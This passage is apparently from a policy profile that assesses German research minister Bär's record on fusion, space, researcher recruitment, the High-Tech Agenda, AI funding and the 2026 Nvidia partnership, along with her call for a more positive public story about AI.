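Fusion is the most ambitious part of the agenda. A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. The cabinet adopted a fusion action plan at the start of October 2025. On 8 October, Bär (2025) told the Bundestag that more than two billion euros were planned for fusion research by 2029, and that this would make it possible to build the world's first fusion power plant in Germany.

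The ministry has opened funding programmes for basic fusion technologies and for exploratory approaches, and has begun to set up two hubs, one for reactors that hold the fuel in place with magnets and one for those that compress it with lasers. German start-ups, including Proxima Fusion and Marvel Fusion, are working on both types and took part in the partner dialogue of January 2026. The power plant remains an aim. Two billion euros can pay for a serious research programme, but researchers still have to solve the physics and engineering problems, and someone would have to finance the construction.

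In space policy, Bär has so far mostly presented other people's successes. In April 2026 she opened her remarks to the Bundestag with the American moon mission Artemis, whose spacecraft used a European service module. She passed on the German astronaut Matthias Maurer's report that the crew had found the technology even better than in the simulator. Airbus had been building these modules in Bremen for the European Space Agency long before Bär became minister. The national space strategy and the work on quantum communication by satellite also predate her. Her own additions include a Space Innovation Hub, which the government lists as started, and a stronger emphasis on defence. In October 2025 she said that Germany wanted to use space for its security as well as for civilian purposes.

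### Recruiting and protecting researchers

Bär's programme to attract researchers from abroad started sooner than most of her projects. "1,000 Heads Plus", which the ministry also calls the Global Minds Initiative, began on 28 July 2025, less than three months after she took office. It is open to researchers from postdoctoral level upwards. When the Greens asked how the government was responding to political attacks on academic freedom in countries such as the United States and Hungary, the government cited the programme as part of its response.

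The programme started quickly because it builds on existing schemes. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and the German Research Foundation could take applications straight away, and the German Academic Exchange Service later added its own offer. By the end of April 2026, the three organisations had approved 286 people: 99 life scientists, 91 natural scientists, 62 engineers and 34 scholars in the humanities and social sciences. About a third of them had begun work in Germany. At that rate, the programme would reach 1,000 approvals in early 2028, within the parliamentary term. The programme is funded, but approvals are a weaker measure of its success than the number of researchers who arrive and stay.

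Bär's ministry also deals with the risks of international research. The government still permits cooperation with authoritarian states where the benefit to Germany or Europe is clear, but it has kept the freeze on cooperation with Russia and Belarus. On 18 December 2025 the federal government, the states and the main science organisations agreed on a National Platform for Research Security, which is meant to help universities and institutes judge whether a partnership could lead to espionage or misuse. The talks had begun in October 2024 under the previous government, and Bär's ministry concluded them. The platform was due to launch in autumn 2026.

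In July 2026 Bär warned that science was increasingly under threat, as Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Forschungsministerin sieht Wissenschaft zunehmend bedroht* (2026) reported. The dangers included attacks on scientists, threats against institutions and suspected espionage. A security platform can help against espionage, but it does much less for a professor threatened over a public statement.

### Praise for the plan, doubts about the pace

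Research organisations have largely welcomed the High-Tech Agenda. In the *Fraunhofer executive board statement on the presentation of the High-Tech Agenda* (2026), Constantin Häfner, an executive board member of the applied research organisation Fraunhofer, called it a tangible blueprint for competitiveness in AI, microelectronics and fusion. Fraunhofer's president hoped the roadmaps would bring technologies into industry faster. Fraunhofer knows the subject well, but it also receives part of its basic funding from Bär's ministry and works in the fields the agenda favours.

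The Stifterverband, an association through which companies and foundations support science, put more weight on implementation. In June 2026, in *Gipfel für Forschung und Innovation*, it called for determined joint work on the agenda and said that growth depended on the ability to carry it out.

The Greens are much more critical. They say Bär's best-known initiatives partly continue existing work by the ministry and research organisations, and that delays and coalition disputes often hold up her new ideas. The list of measures only partly supports the point about continuity, but the state of her laws in April 2026 supports the complaint about delays. The Greens also asked when the ministry's social media posts prioritise scientific content and when they prioritise the minister. The ministry replied that every post focuses on scientific content.

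The German government answered that all the planned laws were moving forward and that it was too early to measure how much private investment the High-Tech Agenda had attracted. It plans to take stock for the first time at a "High-Tech Summit" in spring 2027, according to the Bundestag's *Stand nach einem Jahr Hightech Agenda Deutschland* (2026). Almost half of the parliamentary term will be over by then.

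In early December 2026 the Greens asked again how the ministry awards its funds and how they are distributed by region, the Bundestag's *Grüne fragen nach Verteilung von BMFTR-Fördermitteln* (2026) reported. In April the government had declined to break its spending down by state, saying that many recipients work across the country and that their registered address would be misleading.

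## Artificial intelligence: her programmes and public statements

Bär influences AI policy mainly by choosing which AI research projects her ministry funds, within the budget the Bundestag approves. She also coordinates the High-Tech Agenda. She has much less influence over the rules for companies that sell or use AI.

### Who decides what

Most of those rules come from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and puts duties on the providers and users of systems that could do serious harm, for example in hiring or medicine. The act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to name the authorities that enforce it. Karsten Wildberger's digital ministry leads the work on the German law that names them, and its draft gives most of the supervision to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms. Bär can comment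 on such a bill and vote on it in cabinet, like any other minister.

The European Commission, rather than either minister, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The act exempts AI developed purely for scientific research. Much of the work that Bär's ministry funds therefore falls outside the act until someone turns it into a product.

Bär shares several other decisions. The economy ministry has its own role in industrial AI, and large computing centres need money from the EU, the states or private investors. In December 2025 her ministry told the Greens, in a reply on behalf of the federal government, that universities and research institutes generally decide for themselves which AI systems they use (Bundesregierung 2025).

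### AI in the High-Tech Agenda

The agenda's target is for AI to generate a tenth of Germany's economic output by 2030. This is ambitious but hard to check. If a carmaker plans its production with AI, a statistician could count all, a small part or none of its output as generated by AI. The target also depends mostly on companies, which Bär can encourage and subsidise but cannot direct.

In 2025, her ministry spent about 204 million euros directly on AI, the fourth-largest amount among the agenda's six key technologies.

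The Greens cited a European Commission estimate that the EU has less than 5 percent of the world's computing power for AI, compared with 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. The German government wants at least one of the "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that the EU plans to support. The Commission expects each to cost 3 to 5 billion euros to build and run, most of which a private consortium would have to raise. Even 3 billion euros is almost 15 times what Bär's ministry spent on AI in 2025, so she can support a German bid but could not finance a centre on her own.

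Two smaller "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to computing power and advice, are further along. In December 2025 the government placed them at the University of Stuttgart's supercomputing centre and at the research centre in Jülich. The Jülich project uses JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in September 2025. The EU, the research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for it and had agreed on it well before Bär became minister.

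The ministry also pays for several programmes that train AI researchers or bring them to Germany. The Bundesregierung gave these figures in December 2025:

| Programme | Federal money | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Humboldt Professorships for AI, for leading researchers from abroad | About 85 million euros in prize money, 2020 to 2031 | 20 professorships filled from 2020 to 2024 |
| Konrad Zuse Schools, three graduate schools for AI | About 25 million euros, 2021 to 2027 | 420 master's and doctoral students supported |
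| Postdoc-NeT-AI, short visits for early-career researchers | 216,803 euros in 2025 | 537 researchers supported; at least 23 later took longer-term jobs in Germany |

All three programmes started before Bär took office. Prize money for the professorships came to about 45 million euros in the six years to 2025, and about 40 million is planned for the next six. The best-known AI recruitment scheme would therefore shrink slightly while the government presents AI as a priority. The government also said it had no data on how many AI experts trained in Germany leave the country, so nobody can tell whether these programmes bring in more people than Germany loses.

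### AI in science and robotics

The Greens asked how much of the High-Tech Agenda's money was for AI in science. The government gave no figure, saying it could not clearly separate projects that use AI for research from the rest because each discipline funds AI as part of its own work. This is a reasonable objection to giving a precise total, but the government also declined to say what it planned to spend by 2029 on research into AI methods themselves, saying it does not comment on decisions still in progress.

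Part of its reasoning was that no general-purpose AI tool for scientific discovery existed. That argument soon became outdated, because the same general-purpose models now do research-level work in several fields. If one tool serves many disciplines, the case for buying access and computing time centrally is stronger.

The European Commission proposed something of this kind in October 2025, a virtual institute called RAISE that would pool computing power, data, researchers and funding, with 108 million euros for a pilot phase. The German government took part in the consultations but wanted the EU to act only where it could add something that member states could not. It did not tell the Greens what role Germany would play.

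In January 2026, a joint programme of the German federal and state governments began seven years of funding for a research cluster on "Reasonable Artificial Intelligence" at the Technical University of Darmstadt. SPRIND, the agency for breakthrough innovation, has run competitions for AI developers. Its competitions take an average of 14 days from application to signed contract, which is very fast for public funding and close to what Bär promised when she spoke of cutting bureaucracy. The planned Research Data Act will have no special rules for AI.

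Bär inherited the Robotics Institute Germany, a network of universities and research institutes that the ministry has funded since 2024, with about 20 million euros over four years. Robotics became much more prominent in German AI policy in October 2026, when the government made an agreement with the American chipmaker Nvidia.

### The agreement with Nvidia

On 19 October 2026, two federal ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia at the government's Invest in Germany Summit in Berlin. Nvidia leads the market for chips for training AI models. Chancellor Merz opened the summit and appeared on stage with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

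Reports differ on which German ministries signed the AI partnership with Nvidia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*, mentioned a memorandum with the economy ministry but added that Nvidia referred to two ministries. ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) also reported two. EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) identified them as the economy ministry and the research ministry, which Bär leads. Her ministry's involvement is plausible, since the agreement covers developing new technology as well as using it in industry. However, EconoTimes did not mention Bär herself, and Merz presented the partnership in public, so her ministry's signature is not good evidence that she shaped the deal.

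The partners want to develop models for "physical AI", which controls robots, vehicles and machines. They also plan specialised models for industry based on two of Nvidia's model families, Nemotron and Cosmos. Both are open, so companies can download them, adapt them and run them on their own computers. Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI* describes the wider aim as spreading industrial AI and building an industry around it in Europe. According to a preview published on the day of the signing, *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), about a dozen German companies were expected to take part, including Siemens, Audi and the AI company Black Forest Labs.

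The government announced neither a budget nor a timetable. Media reports put the sum at more than 100 million euros, but Hintze pointed out in *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* that nobody had explained how the partners would divide the money, who would own the finished models or what each side had committed to. Nvidia separately plans to invest in four German start-ups (Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace) but has not disclosed the amounts.

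Some of the groundwork already exists. Deutsche Telekom, Nvidia and the data centre company Polarise have built a billion-euro computing centre for industrial AI in Munich. A German research consortium is developing open language models in a project called SOOFI, with 20 million euros of federal money. In August 2026 it presented a first small model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Funding was due to run out that summer, and Hintze expected the new agreement to keep the project going.

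The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked researchers about the plan before the announcement. It published their answers on the day of the signing in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026). Overall, the researchers considered cooperation sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software.

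Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, said that doing without Nvidia would currently be unrealistic. He liked that companies could run the models themselves and keep control of their data, but thought that a few hundred million euros would not be enough. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich said the partnership was a necessary interim step but must not be the end point, and wanted Germany to look for other chip suppliers at the same time.

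The two disagreed somewhat about computing power. Ommer argued that a country has to run its own powerful computers if it wants to shape AI independently. Glauner considered capital, entrepreneurship, simpler regulation and cheaper energy more important. Both advised Europe to be wary of competing to build ever larger language models. Glauner preferred efficient models and industrial applications, while Ommer pointed to models for other kinds of data, which need far fewer resources. Ommer has a professional interest in such models, because his research group helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion and former members of the group founded Black Forest Labs.

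Their judgement is compatible with Bär's view, in her foreword to the High-Tech Agenda, that sovereignty leaves room for partnerships. But this partnership could deepen the dependence it is supposed to reduce. A German company that adapts Nvidia's models and runs them on Nvidia's chips and software may control its own data but still find it expensive to change supplier. The agreement will do more for sovereignty if the ministries also fund work on alternatives.

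### From "your imagination" to sound film

Bär made her earliest prominent statements on AI during her time in the Chancellery, when she promoted the national AI strategy of November 2018. On 16 December 2018 the taz, a left-leaning Berlin newspaper, published an interview with her from its magazine *FUTURZWEI*. Harald Welzer and Peter Unfried asked her how she saw artificial intelligence, and they also discussed people's fears and conservatism. The headline, "Flugtaxis sprengen Ihre Fantasie" (roughly "Air taxis are too much for your imagination"), was a retort about the idea that had made her famous that spring.

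The retort fits her argument from that autumn that people's thinking has to change first. Her May 2025 call to stop avoiding every risk was about technology and growth in general, so it is not a position on AI safety.

She applied the same idea to AI on 20 October 2026, the morning after the Nvidia signing, in an interview with *Morgenmagazin*, the breakfast programme of the public broadcaster ARD. "We have to tell the AI story much more positively," she said, according to *Bundesforschungsministerin Bär fordert "positivere Erzählung" von KI*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute. She argued that there had always been upheavals and that life had always gone on afterwards. As an example, she said that silent films had once demonstrated against sound film, presumably meaning the people who worked in them.

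She added that AI would triumph in Germany if people used it, and that the German *Mittelstand* had the greatest potential in the world. The *Mittelstand* consists of small and medium-sized companies, many of them family-owned and highly specialised. Merz had made a similar appeal the evening before, when he asked these companies to let AI work with their data.

### Testing the comparison

The history of sound film supports part of Bär's argument. Around 1930, German associations of musicians and variety artists campaigned against sound film, warning that it would ruin art and livelihoods. Cinema instead found new audiences and created new jobs for sound engineers, composers and screenwriters, gains that people who considered only the losses largely missed.

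But the protesters were right about their own jobs. Cinemas had employed thousands of musicians to accompany silent films, and within a few years they hardly needed any. The film industry continued, but many of these musicians had to find other work during the Depression. If AI causes a similar upheaval, the people affected will want to know who pays for retraining and how quickly the change will come, and they will not learn this from a more positive story. Bär's ministry is no longer responsible for retraining, so she could not answer much of this herself.

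The comparison also covers only one industry. Sound film replaced one skill in one kind of workplace, and musicians could still play in cafés, theatres and radio orchestras. AI affects many occupations at once, including some that displaced workers might otherwise move into. One past success is therefore weak evidence, though these differences do not prove that the outcome will be worse.

Her point about use is stronger, because Germany has many manufacturers with decades of data about their machines and processes. Glauner named industrial AI and robotics as fields where the country has an advantage. At a factory in Erlangen, Siemens is testing AI applications with Nvidia's technology. It estimates that digital simulations could cut the engineering work for new circuit boards by up to 85 percent, according to EconoTimes. That is a best case from a company with an interest in the result. Siemens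 is also one of Germany's largest corporations, and a firm with 80 employees and no data specialists would find it harder to achieve something similar. The government wants Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of companies, researchers, officials and trade groups, to help such firms do so.

It is also doubtful that pessimism is what holds German companies back. Glauner's list of obstacles was mostly about money and rules, and Made for Germany, a business initiative of about 150 companies and investors, named high costs and regulation. The Greens' questions of 2025 include figures from *Researcher of the Future*, an international survey in which 37 percent of researchers in Germany saw AI as an opportunity, compared with 68 percent in China and 29 percent in the United States. American companies lead the field even though American researchers were less enthusiastic than German ones. Researchers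 are not company owners, but a country can apparently do very well in AI without a particularly positive story about it.

### Regulation and risk

A month before the ARD interview, Germany was debating whether to slow down AI development. Karl Lauterbach of the SPD, a former health minister who became chair of the Bundestag's research committee in 2025, warned that people could misuse the technology.

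Bär's comparison with the musicians of 1930, who feared that sound film would take their work, does not address warnings that criminals could use AI to attack a hospital's computers. The fact that people adapt to new technology does little to show whether deliberate misuse can be prevented or whether developers can keep control of powerful systems. Answering those questions requires evidence about the models and their safeguards.

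AFP's report of the interview contains no remark by Bär on the AI Act, safety testing, misuse or the loss of human control. Her optimism does not imply that she opposes regulation, because a minister can want companies to use AI widely and also want strict tests for the most powerful models.

On 27 October 2026, Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) summarised a federal government answer to parliament on AI safety. The government sees a need for more research on the safety of powerful AI, is expanding its ability to analyse and evaluate advanced models independently, and supports common safety standards. This is the government's position rather than a statement by Bär, and it commits her only as a member of the cabinet.

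Still, the first of these points directly concerns her field. She cannot write Germany's AI law, but she can fund research on how to test models, detect misuse and keep automated systems under human control without a new law. Her ministry had committed 178 million euros to AI by April 2026, with no separate figure for safety research.
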